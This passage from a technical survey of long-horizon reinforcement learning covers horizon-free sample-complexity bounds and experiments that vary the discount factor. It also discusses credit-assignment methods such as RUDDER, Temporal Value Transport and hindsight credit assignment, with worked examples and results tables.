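The logarithm came partly from how these algorithms explore. They favour actions they have rarely tried, and the standard proof adds up 1/n for the n-th visit to each state-action pair. That sum grows with the logarithm of the number of visits, which can be as large as the total number of steps across all episodes. Zhang and colleagues use early episodes to collect enough visits to each pair that the counts later grow only by a factor independent of H.

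Another source was that the value of a state depends on how much time is left, so one estimate of the transition probabilities must be accurate for H different value functions. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that, without negative rewards, extra time can never lower the optimal value. If one rounds the values of 10 states down to multiples of 0.01, the list of values can change at most 1,000 times, however long the episode is. The full proof uses the same idea with a more careful kind of rounding.

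The last column below gives each formula's value for 10 states, 2 actions, 1,000 steps and a target accuracy of 0.1, again without constants and other logarithms.

| Result | Year | Episodes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ji and Du | 2021 | (SA/ε² + S²A/ε) log H | 28,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 2021 | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | depends on an unstated constant in the exponent |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2022 | S⁹A³/ε² | 800 billion |
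| Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 8 billion |
| Lower bound | | SA/ε² | 2,000 |

The lower bound is the same as for contextual bandits, which are one-step problems with immediate rewards. So at very high accuracy, a long delay requires no extra episodes beyond logarithmic factors. At ordinary accuracy, the term S⁸A³/ε dominates, and the guarantee that includes log H is far better. In this example, H would need more than 800,000 digits before the newest formula gave the smaller number. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the S⁸A³/ε term can be reduced or reflects a real difference between long tasks and one-step tasks.

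### Sampling errors and approximation errors

These results are consistent with the approximation-error bound, which grows with the square of the effective horizon. That bound covers the worst possible pattern of errors, whereas sampling errors are random and shrink as the data set grows.

Treating sampling errors as worst-case approximation errors greatly overestimates the data required. With N samples of each state-action pair, the estimated value of the next state is off by about 1/((1−γ)√N), because values range up to 1/(1−γ). The approximation-error bound multiplies this error by roughly 1/(1−γ)². By this calculation, keeping the loss below ε would take about 1/((1−γ)⁶ε²) samples of each pair, which is a million times the minimax requirement at γ = 0.99.

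A neural network that cannot represent the true values makes errors that more data does not remove. The horizon-free algorithms avoid these errors because they store a separate entry for every state and action and plan exactly with their estimated model. Their guarantees therefore do not cover an agent that relies on a fitted function.

### Bounds based on the span

When a problem has no natural end and the designer cares about the average reward per step, researchers can often replace the effective horizon with the span. The span is the difference in long-run total reward between the best and worst starting states under an optimal policy. It is enough because only differences between states affect the agent's decisions.

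Suppose the corridor task restarts whenever the agent opens the door. The best state, at the door with the key, is worth about one reward more than the start. The worst state, at the door without the key, is worth about one reward less than the start, because the agent has to walk back. The span is therefore about 2, even though the delay is 500 steps.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) contains a bound of this type for agents that must also keep a cost within limits. If α is the accuracy as a share of the largest possible value, the number of samples grows as

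(B + span)/α² + 1/(α(1−γ))

where B limits the expected time the agent spends in states that it eventually leaves for good. If B and the span add up to 10, γ is 0.999 and α is 1%, this comes to 200,000, compared with 10 million in the earlier table.

The delay in the corridor still increases the data required. The average reward is about 0.002 per step, so α must be smaller than that to distinguish success from failure. B can also be hundreds of steps, because an agent that starts at the door without the key needs 500 steps to fetch it.

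### Problems too large for a table

Extensions to larger problems must replace the table with some other structure. In a linear mixture problem, the unknown environment is a weighted average of d known ones, so the learner only has to find d weights. Efficient algorithms with almost no dependence on the horizon already exist for this case. In a linear Markov decision process, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of each state and action, but the number of unknown quantities grows with the number of states.

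Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) proved the first horizon-free regret bound for the linear case in *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes*. With d features, the total reward lost over K episodes grows as d⁵·⁵√K, with only logarithmic factors of the horizon H. They describe the algorithm as computationally inefficient, so the result bounds the data needed but does not yet provide a practical method.

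According to *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025), most work on horizon-free learning still concerned tabular or linear problems. The paper also shows that when an agent learns from a fixed data set and the true environment belongs to a finite set of candidates, a simple method that estimates a model and plans with it needs a number of episodes that does not grow with H, even logarithmically. *Eluder dimension* (2026) covers agents that collect their own data and use function approximation, again assuming a limit on the total return. Its bounds are tighter when the best policy has a low expected cost.

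Under weaker assumptions, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially, even with a simulator. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) showed this in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, where they assumed only that the optimal action values are linear in known features. Knowing that a function can represent the right answer therefore does not guarantee that an agent can find it with a reasonable amount of data.

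### Predicting where deep reinforcement learning succeeds

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested theoretical bounds against the performance of deep networks. They listed every state and transition of 155 deterministic tasks from Atari and Procgen games and MiniGrid puzzles, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. They then trained two common algorithms on each task for five million steps. PPO, which adjusts a policy network directly, found an optimal policy in 95 tasks. DQN, which trains a network to estimate action values by bootstrapping, found one in 117.

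In 104 of the tasks, an agent can act optimally by choosing the action that would earn the most if every later action were random. PPO solved 77% of these tasks, but only 29% of the others.

This observation led Laidlaw and colleagues to define another "effective horizon", unrelated to 1/(1−γ). Their definition uses a planner that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with m random continuations to the end of the episode, and compares the average returns. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) at which this planner has at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. The experience the planner needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon.

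Delay alone barely affects the measure. In one of their examples, every correct action earns 1 immediately, and in another, the same rewards all arrive at the end of the episode. The measure is small in both because the random continuations run to the end and collect the late rewards. But if only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, the measure is about as large as the episode length.

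By this standard, the corridor is hard if the agent has little time to spare, because random steps rarely lead to the door. The version with a moving walkway is easy, because once the agent has the key, it reaches the door whatever it does.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several bounds with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed in the tasks they solved. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a bound ordered the tasks exactly by difficulty.

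| Basis of the bound | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31-fold | 67-fold |
| Lookahead that ignores all later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000-fold | 80,000-fold |
| Number of states, actions and steps | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20-fold | 31-fold |
| Number of actions and steps only | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion-fold | 55 billion-fold |

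The third row is the most closely related to the tabular results above. Its estimates are roughly the right size, but they give little indication of which tasks are hard. The estimates are for an agent that explores systematically, whereas PPO and DQN explore largely at random.

The evidence is weaker for changes to a task. When the researchers added intermediate rewards to the MiniGrid puzzles, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the bound that ignores later rewards had a higher correlation, 0.70.

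Computing the measure requires a complete table of the task, so designers can't use it to predict how difficult a new, large problem will be. The researchers couldn't compute it for seven full-length Atari games, so they only compared the simple planner with the two deep algorithms. The planner beat both in two games and one of them in three more. All of these tasks were deterministic, so they lacked the noise between action and reward that makes full returns variable over long delays.

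## Controlled experiments that vary the discount factor and the task length

The theoretical results mostly describe worst cases. To find out what happens in particular problems, researchers change γ or the task length and keep everything else the same. Several of these experiments show that an agent can learn a better policy by using a lower γ than the one that defines its goal. Long tasks also remain hard even without discounting.

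### Planning with an inaccurate model

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two discount factors that most work treats as one. The evaluation discount factor, γₑ, is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is. The agent can plan with a different γ, as long as the designer still evaluates the resulting policy with γₑ.

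In their setting, the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of each state-action pair. It then computes the best policy as if the estimates were correct. With probability at least 1−δ, its loss is at most

(γₑ−γ)/((1−γₑ)(1−γ)) + 2/(1−γ)² × √(log(2SA|Π|/δ)/(2n))

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at this γ under some set of transition probabilities.

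The first term of the bound is the loss from neglecting late rewards. It equals the difference between the two effective horizons, so with γₑ = 0.99 it is 90 when the agent plans at γ = 0.9 and zero when it plans at 0.99. The second term is the loss from errors in the model. Its multiplier, 2/(1−γ)², is 200 at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. More data reduces only the second term, so the γ that minimises the bound rises as n grows.

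The count |Π| links this to overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in a small data set. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards matter, so if there are no ties, the same single policy is optimal for all transition probabilities. Raising γ can only add policies to the set. When γ is close to 1, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, unless every state offers the same maximum reward. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024 policies. With more candidates, the planner is more likely to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

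Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of the discount factor γ on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action led to one of five randomly chosen states. For each problem they generated 1,000 data sets of each size, from 5 to 50 trajectories of 10 random steps. They planned with 11 values of γ between 0 and 0.99 and evaluated every resulting policy at γ = 0.99. In a typical problem, the loss was lowest at an intermediate γ and higher on either side. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data.

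They found the same pattern in a planner that had a correct model but could sample only some of the possible futures. Episodes lasted hundreds of steps, yet the planner got the most reward when it looked ahead to an intermediate depth, out of a maximum of 20 steps. The best depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

The bound predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calculated the bound for the same kind of random problem. Below 50,000 samples, the bound was lowest at γ = 0, and above 900,000 it was lowest at γ = 0.99. In the experiments, the U shape appeared with only 50 to 500 observed transitions.

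One reason is that the bound assumes the neglected rewards matter as much as they could. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) derives a bound that also depends on how strongly actions affect the next state and how much values differ between states. If actions don't affect the next state, an agent that considers only immediate rewards loses nothing. The new bound is tighter than the earlier one when the model is accurate enough, which was true for most of the paper's random problems.

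The random problems are a poor guide to long delays because each action can send the agent to any of half the states, so its effects fade quickly and a horizon of two or three steps is nearly enough. In the 500-step corridor, an agent planning with γ = 0.65 would weight the reward at the door by about 10⁻⁹⁴.

Overfitting can also be reduced without shortening the horizon. Arumugam and colleagues kept γ at 0.99 but had the planner assume that the agent would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to errors in the model. The loss curves were almost a mirror image of those for γ, and an intermediate amount of randomness worked best. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) blended the estimated model with the correct average model for a family of similar tasks. The more weight they gave to the correct average, the higher the best γ, even though the agent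 had no additional samples. The model's accuracy therefore limits the useful horizon, and more data is only one way to improve that accuracy.

### Discounting as a penalty on large values

An agent that learns values directly, without a model, can also benefit from a lower γ. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed why by rearranging the one-step TD update. The difference between the target and the current estimate satisfies

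r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)V(s)]

The expression in square brackets is a TD update at the higher discount factor γₑ, with slightly larger rewards and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. Adding a penalty of λV(s)² to the learning objective, with λ = (γₑ−γ)/(2γ), produces this extra term. For example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 gives the same estimates after every update as keeping 0.99, multiplying the rewards by 1.1, reducing the step size by 9% and adding a penalty with λ = 0.05.

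Penalties of this kind are a standard form of regularisation, which restricts a fitted function so that it follows the noise in its data less closely. This penalty acts only on states the agent visits, so it has little effect on rarely visited states. Consistent with this, Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly.

The tests used 1,000 random versions of a 4 × 4 grid and scored value estimates at an evaluation discount factor of γₑ = 0.99. When data was scarce, a lower γ made the estimates considerably more accurate. A conventional penalty on the size of the parameters, with γ kept at 0.99, helped about as much. Both methods helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, because a short record of its experience then represented the whole grid less well.

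A second set of experiments used simulated robots trained for at most 200,000 steps and scored on the undiscounted return. With 200,000 steps of data, values of γ around 0.99 worked best, and with less data, lower values were generally better. The results varied widely between robots. In some cases, a penalty on the network's parameters at γ = 0.999 improved performance more than lowering γ did. The penalty is attractive for tasks with long delays because it does not require the agent to neglect late rewards.

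### The action gap

Even with plenty of data, an agent can choose badly if its estimates are not precise enough to separate the best action from the others. The difference in value between two actions is called the action gap. In the earlier corridor example, where one wrong step delays a reward 100 steps away by two steps, the gap is

γ¹⁰⁰ − γ¹⁰² = γ¹⁰⁰(1−γ²)

A mistake that forfeits the reward altogether costs γ¹⁰⁰, and the two gaps respond differently to γ.

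| γ | Gap if the mistake delays the reward by two steps | Gap if the mistake forfeits the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000005 | 0.000027 |
| 0.99 | 0.0073 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.0018 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

At γ = 0.9, the reward is too heavily discounted for either mistake to matter much. At γ = 0.999, the reward keeps most of its weight, but so does a reward that arrives two steps later, so the delay makes little difference. The gap caused by the two-step delay is largest at γ ≈ 0.990, where the effective horizon is about as long as the time until the reward. If the reward is 500 steps away, the largest gap at any γ is only 0.0015. Each wrong step therefore becomes harder to detect as the task gets longer.

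Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems*, proved a general bound on action gaps. If the agent can travel from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, it can undo any mistake within about D steps, so no action gap exceeds (1−γ^(D+1)) times the value of the best state. If that value stays bounded, as it does when the agent can earn only one reward, every gap shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. If the agent can earn a reward at every step, the value of the best state grows with the horizon and the gaps can stay above zero.

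Lehnert and colleagues' main experiment tested whether a network can represent the correct values at all. An agent collected fruit on a 5 × 5 grid and earned a reward of 1 for each piece. They calculated the correct value of each of the 1,386,375 states for a range of discount factors and trained networks to reproduce these values. The agent then moved to whichever neighbouring cell had the highest predicted value. Poor exploration, scarce data and bootstrapping could not explain any failure, because the networks learned from the correct value of every state.

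Both networks produced poor policies when γ was very low or very high. The smaller one, with 50 hidden units, deteriorated much faster from γ = 0.8 upwards, while the larger one worked over a much wider range of γ. Longer training and different learning rates made little difference. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the failures at high γ to small action gaps and more complex value functions, but acknowledge that the networks may also have been hard to optimise.

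### Noisy returns in long robot tasks

In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022), Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared discount factors in simulated robot tasks of up to 2,000 steps. In one task, the robot has to visit 15 zones as quickly as possible. In another, each zone also has a deadline, and the episode ends if the robot misses one. In the last, visiting a zone changes its colour, and the robot must make all six zones the same colour. The robot earns frequent rewards for progress and a bonus for finishing early, so it can learn without special exploration methods.

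PPO achieved a higher undiscounted return with γ = 0.99 than with γ = 1 in all three tasks, even though γ = 1 matches the designers' goal of maximising undiscounted return. The difference was largest in the task with deadlines. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of only 0.00004, so the better-performing agent gave almost no weight to rewards in the second half of an episode when it made its first decisions.

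The explanation appears to be noise in the returns. When the researchers ran the same policy 20 times from the same starting point, the variance of the undiscounted return increased sharply with episode length, while the variance at γ = 0.99 remained fairly low. PPO uses a value network to estimate whether an action did better than expected, and noisy returns make that network inaccurate. States early in a long episode have the noisiest returns, so they can dominate the network's training and worsen its predictions for other states.

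Li and colleagues then changed the value network to predict the variance of the return as well as its mean. Where the predicted variance is high, the network makes smaller adjustments to its estimate. With this change, training at γ = 1 gave an average undiscounted return of 16.19 in the task with deadlines, compared with 14.15 for ordinary PPO at γ = 0.99. In the other two tasks its return was less than 1% lower than ordinary PPO's, at 23.36 against 23.48 for visiting the zones and 16.33 against 16.45 for matching colours. The disadvantage of γ = 1 therefore came largely from how PPO learned, although discounting still generally let the agent learn from less experience.

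Discounting also had a visible drawback. In one difficult layout, two zones were about to reach their deadlines. The agents trained at γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most soon failed. The modified agents trained at γ = 1 went straight to the two urgent zones every time. Without deadlines, the discounted agents often left remote zones until last, which earned them early rewards quickly but made them slow to finish.

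### The combination lock

In these robot tasks, changing γ altered both the agent's goal and the noise in its training. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler task to isolate the effect of bootstrapping. With γ fixed at 1 throughout, the reward kept its full weight however many steps away it was.

The task is a combination lock with H states in a row. Each state has two actions. The correct one moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the last state, so the value of each state is minus the number of steps remaining. The researchers chose the correct actions and the order of the states at random and kept them fixed. The network receives each state as a string of binary digits unrelated to its position, so it has to memorise the correct action for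 every state.

Two versions of DQN were trained on locks with 256 to 4,096 states, one with one-step targets and the other with 64-step returns. In the longest lock, information from the goal passes through about 4,095 estimates to reach the start with one-step targets, but only about 64 with 64-step returns.

The researchers supplied the data, so neither version had to explore. Each version trained on the data set that suited it better. The one-step version learned from single steps that covered every state and action evenly. The 64-step version learned from sequences of 64 actions, either all correct or all wrong, starting from evenly distributed states. The one-step version did worse on these sequences. Both versions used the same network and trained for five million updates.

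As the lock became longer, the success rate of the one-step version fell faster. Park and colleagues compared two kinds of error to find out why. The TD error, the difference between an estimate and its target, was similar for both versions. The value error, the difference between an estimate and the true value, was much larger for the one-step version and increased with distance from the goal.

A network can match its targets closely and still have large value errors, because the targets contain the network's own estimates. Without discounting, the gaps between estimates and targets add up in full. If every estimate is 0.1 above its target, the error at the start of a 4,096-state lock is about 410 with one-step targets and about 6.4 with 64-step targets.

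These errors do the most harm near the start, where the accumulated error is largest and the action gap is smallest. In the first state, the correct action has a value of about −4,095, and the wrong action's value is only 1 lower because it leaves the agent in place. Near the goal, a wrong action adds thousands of steps.

Park and colleagues tried to improve the one-step version with larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates to the copy of the network that supplies the targets. These changes did little to raise the success rate or reduce the value errors, while the 64-step version did far better at its default size. They acknowledge that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still succeed. They conclude that one-step learning scales poorly with the horizon, even if it does not become impossible.

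Since nothing was discounted, the reward losing weight with delay cannot explain the failures. The length of the bootstrapping chain itself causes difficulty. However, the two versions differ in slightly more than that length. In the 64-step data, the agent always follows a wrong action with 63 more wrong ones, so the target for that action includes 63 extra penalties. In the first state, this widens the gap between the two actions from 1 to 64, which may account for part of the 64-step version's advantage. The one-step version's errors also grow with distance from the goal, which is more direct evidence that errors accumulate, because it does not depend on comparing the two versions.

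The lock also makes long returns look better than they would in many real tasks. Nothing random happens in it, so a 64-step return contains no noise, whereas noise was the main problem in the robot tasks of Li and colleagues. Half of the 64-step sequences are flawless, but an agent that collects its own data would rarely produce such sequences early in training. Because the correct actions are random, the network can't use what it learns in one state to guess the correct action in another. Most practical tasks have more structure, so we cannot infer from the lock at what length one-step learning would fail in them. Park and colleagues also ran much larger robotics experiments, where hierarchical policies and targets similar to the 64-step returns can be tested under less artificial conditions.

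### Learning several discount factors at once

Lowering γ makes values easier to learn but gives late rewards less weight. An agent can try to combine the advantages of low and high γ by learning a separate value function for each of several discount factors from the same experience.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trained one network to estimate values for many discount factors γ at once. They originally wanted to imitate hyperbolic discounting, which describes many choices by people and animals better than exponential discounting does. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+kt), where k sets how quickly the weight falls. With k = 1, this weight is the average of γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1, so an agent can approximate hyperbolic values by averaging the exponentially discounted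 values it has learned for different γ.

Hyperbolic weights fall much more slowly than exponential ones at long delays. Between 100 and 500 steps, the hyperbolic weight with k = 1 drops by a factor of about 5, from 1% to 0.2%. The exponential weight with a single γ of 0.99 drops by a factor of more than 50.

Fedus and colleagues also found that learning values for several discount factors, even as a side task, often improved the Atari performance of Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN. This benefit did not depend on hyperbolic discounting. Predicting rewards over many horizons may simply help the network learn more useful features of the game, so the improvement is not in itself evidence that the agent learned from longer delays.

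In the same year, Romoff and colleagues proposed a related method called TD(Δ), which divides a long-horizon value function into parts with shorter horizons. For a fixed policy, the difference between the values at γ = 0.999 and γ = 0.99, written d(s), satisfies

d(s) = 0.009 × E[v₀.₉₉(s′)] + 0.999 × E[d(s′)]

where E is the average over possible next states s′. The agent can learn the values at γ = 0.99 relatively quickly and then learn the difference as a separate value function, in which the first term plays the role of the reward. Adding the two gives the value at γ = 0.999.

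This only partly solves the problem, because the equation for d still has a discount factor of 0.999. With one-step targets, information about a distant reward still has to pass through as many estimates as before. The same is true of the highest discount factor in Fedus and colleagues' network.

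## Controlled experiments with one decisive early action and a late reward

Changing γ or the length of a task affects many decisions at once. To study a single long delay, researchers build tasks in which one early action determines a late reward, with unrelated rewards in between. The best-known example is key-to-door, a three-phase task in simulated 3D rooms from *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018). In the first room, the agent can pick up a key, which earns nothing. It then spends 30 seconds, or 450 steps, in a second room collecting apples worth five points each. In the third room, it can open a door to collect a final reward, but only if it took the key.

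As in the corridor, the agent needs no memory to act well at the door. Hung and colleagues tested memory separately. In one task, the agent sees a coloured square at the start and, after the apples, has to choose the matching square from four. A memory-equipped agent with γ = 0.96, an effective horizon of only 25 steps, solved this task because the reward comes soon after the choice. In a harder version, the agent first has to look for the square. The same agent scored only slightly better than chance in this version, because it never learned to search and saw the square only by accident.

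### How unrelated rewards hide the effect

Suppose the middle phase contains N independent rewards, each with variance σ², and taking the key raises the expected return by Δ. The unrelated rewards add Nσ² to the variance of the return. An agent that compares the average return of n episodes with the key and n episodes without it sees a difference of Δ on average, with a variance of 2Nσ²/n. For Δ to be twice the standard deviation of that difference, the agent needs

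n = 8Nσ²/Δ²

episodes of each kind. If the corridor contained 500 random rewards of +1 or −1 between the key and the door, this would come to 4,000 episodes with the key and 4,000 without. In the original corridor, where nothing else earns a reward, one of each is enough. Doubling the number of distracting rewards doubles the requirement, and halving the effect of the key quadruples it. An untrained agent may also take the key in only 1% of episodes. It would then need about 2,000 episodes with the key, and so about 200,000 in total.

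Hung and colleagues derived the same relationship for policy-gradient methods, which make an action more or less likely depending on the return that followed it. Once the apples contribute most of the variance, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update for the first room is inversely proportional to that variance. In their standard apple room, each of 120 squares holds an apple with probability 0.3. An agent that collects them all earns 180 points on average, with a variance of 630 and a standard deviation of about 25 points. Subtracting the expected return from the actual one does not remove this noise, because it arises after the agent has left the first room. Discounting removes it, but at γ = 0.96 it also reduces a reward 450 steps away to a hundred-millionth of its weight.

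The experiments agree with the calculation. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with memory and γ close to 1 learned to search for the coloured square. With one-point apples they learned more slowly, and with five-point apples they failed. In key-to-door, even an agent without a separate memory learned to take the key at γ = 1 when the apple rewards varied little, but did worse as their variance increased. The noise that accumulates during the delay therefore hinders learning in these tasks more than the delay itself does.

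### Redistributing the reward

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) removes the delay by moving reward to earlier steps. It trains an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads an episode step by step, to predict the episode's total return at every step. The change in the prediction from one step to the next becomes the reward for that step. If the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when the agent takes the key, the agent immediately receives 0.8.

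The changes in the prediction add up to the final prediction, and a correction at the end of the episode makes up for any remaining error. Each episode therefore keeps its original total reward, so the same policies remain optimal. If the predictions were perfect, the expected future reward would be zero at every step, and the agent could compare actions by averaging their immediate redistributed rewards.

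The state at the door already shows whether the agent has the key, so the network could predict the return from that state alone, without using the earlier step where the agent picked up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the differences between successive states, so that it has to register the key when the agent picks it up.

One of the paper's test tasks closely matches the variance calculation. The first action decides whether the agent earns a bonus. After that, the agent moves at random between states that add to or subtract from a total, which it receives at the end. The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed over 100 trials. The caption in the paper names a different task, but the methods match this one. Q(λ) is a form of Q-learning that combines returns of different lengths.

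| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

The Monte Carlo requirement grows roughly in proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts, while RUDDER's hardly changes. The LSTM receives the states that cause the noise as input, so it can attribute the noise to them and isolate the effect of the first action.

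In a second task, the first two moves decide whether the agent receives a reward of 150 at the end, but the correct moves also bring an immediate reward of −50, while any others bring 50. At a delay of 6 steps, Q(λ) needed 14,720 episodes and RUDDER about 1,000. At 20 steps, Q(λ) needed 186,874 and RUDDER about 1,050. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe RUDDER's advantage as exponential, but over this range the number of episodes Q(λ) needed grows with the square of the delay. They left Monte Carlo out of this comparison because it does not pass reward information back from state to state, but they note that it solves the task very quickly. The moves after the first two are random but don't affect the return, so a single full return reliably measures the value of the first two.

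Researchers have since tried simpler ways to divide an episode's return among its steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that gives every step an equal share and another that learns step rewards by fitting the return from a random subset of steps.

### Sending value back through memory

Hung and colleagues' own method, Temporal Value Transport, relies on an agent that stores a summary of every step in an external memory. When the agent reaches the door, it has to predict how much reward is coming, and the prediction improves if it retrieves the memory of the first room. The algorithm treats a strong retrieval as a sign that the remembered step mattered. It increases the reward at each earlier step t by

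α × wₜ × V

where V is the value the agent predicts just after the retrieval, wₜ is the share of its attention on the memory of step t, and α is a scaling factor, 0.9 in one of the tasks. Steps less than one effective horizon before the retrieval receive nothing, since ordinary discounted learning already covers them.

At first the agent takes the key only by chance. From those few episodes it learns to recall the first room when it predicts the reward at the door. Each recall sends value back to picking up the key, and the agent starts taking it more often.

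Temporal Value Transport was the only method tested that reliably learned to take the key in the main version of key-to-door. It also learned to search for the coloured square when apples were worth five points, and it learned this faster than the same agent without value transport did when apples were worth nothing. In the first room of key-to-door, its learning target had almost a hundred times less variance than the undiscounted return. It solved a five-phase task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door to see a coloured square and later choose the matching square, with apples to collect between these steps.

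But a memory can help predict a reward without being its cause, so a retrieval may credit the wrong step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also point out that the added rewards, unlike RUDDER's, may change which policy is optimal.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, replaced attention with a form of regression. Their network predicts the current reward from the current state and all earlier states in the episode:

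rₜ ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)]

Here b is the part of the reward attributed to the current state, and c is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate g, between 0 and 1, determines how much the earlier states count at the current step. In key-to-door, g should be close to 1 at the door, and c should be large just after the agent takes the key. Once the network has learned this, the agent receives c(s) as an extra reward as soon as it enters state s, so it is rewarded for taking the key long before it reaches the door.

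Raposo and colleagues tested synthetic returns on a short chain of states in which visiting one particular state earns a reward at the end. They blocked bootstrapping across the last step, so value estimates could not carry the reward back. The agent with synthetic returns still solved the task, and the extra reward was large at the decisive state and near zero elsewhere. In another test, the agent had to catch 20 falling balls but received its whole score at the end. IMPALA, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, caught all 20 after 60 million steps with synthetic returns, but averaged 13 after 200 million steps without them.

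The method assumes that the past matters at only one later moment, because c(s) is a single number that does not depend on which later state the agent reaches. An early action that helps at one point and hurts at another does not fit this model.

### Hindsight credit

Hindsight Credit Assignment leaves each reward where it is and changes how much it counts towards each earlier action. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, define h(a|s, s′) as the probability that the agent chose action a in state s, given that it later reached state s′. They proved that

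q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Σ γᵏ × (h(a|s, Sₜ₊ₖ)/π(a|s)) × Rₜ₊ₖ₊₁]

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and E is the average over episodes in which the agent follows its policy from state s at time t. In full, h also depends on the number of steps k, but a version without this dependence exists. The ratio h/π is above 1 if the action made the later state more likely, below 1 if it made it less likely and exactly 1 if it had no effect.

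Suppose the agent takes the key in 20% of episodes. It opens the door 90% of the time with the key and 10% of the time without it, because the door is sometimes unlocked. The door therefore opens in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of episodes. Without discounting, a reward of 1 for opening the door gives the following values.

| | Take the key | Leave the key |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy, π | 0.20 | 0.80 |
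| Probability given that the door opened, h | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Ratio h/π | 3.46 | 0.38 |
| Value of the action, 0.26 × ratio | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The last row gives the correct values. Every success updates both actions, including the one the agent did not take. If the key has no effect on the apples, the ratio for the apples is 1 for both actions, so they add the same amount to both values and their noise cancels when the agent compares the two.

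To estimate h, the agent trains a network to predict, from an earlier state and a later one, which action it took in the earlier state. This is supervised learning, but h depends on the policy, so the correct probabilities change as the agent improves. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) listed learning these probabilities from limited data as an open problem, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) addresses practical difficulties in estimating the ratio.

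### Crediting rewards instead of states

The example treats "the door opened" as the outcome, but the method uses the full state, which also records whether the agent has the key. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) showed that using the full state brings back the noise from the apples, which the method was meant to remove. When the agent collects an apple while holding the key, the state shows that it took the key, so h is 1 and the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5. When it collects an apple without the key, the ratio for taking the key is 0. An apple worth 1 therefore adds 5 to the estimated value of taking the key in a fifth of episodes and nothing in the others, which is correct on average but noisy.

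If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method is provably equivalent to REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which credits each action with the whole return that follows. States made up of camera images or continuous measurements come close to this case, because almost any action changes some detail of them.

Their alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward, or on learned features of the object that produced it. The contribution of action a to a rewarding outcome u is

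w(s, a, u) = h(a|s, u)/π(a|s) − 1

This compares how likely the reward is after the action with how likely it is under the agent's usual mixture of actions. If the reward would have come anyway, w is 0. In the example, w for the reward at the door is 2.46 if the agent takes the key and −0.62 if it leaves it. For the apples, w is 0 in both cases.
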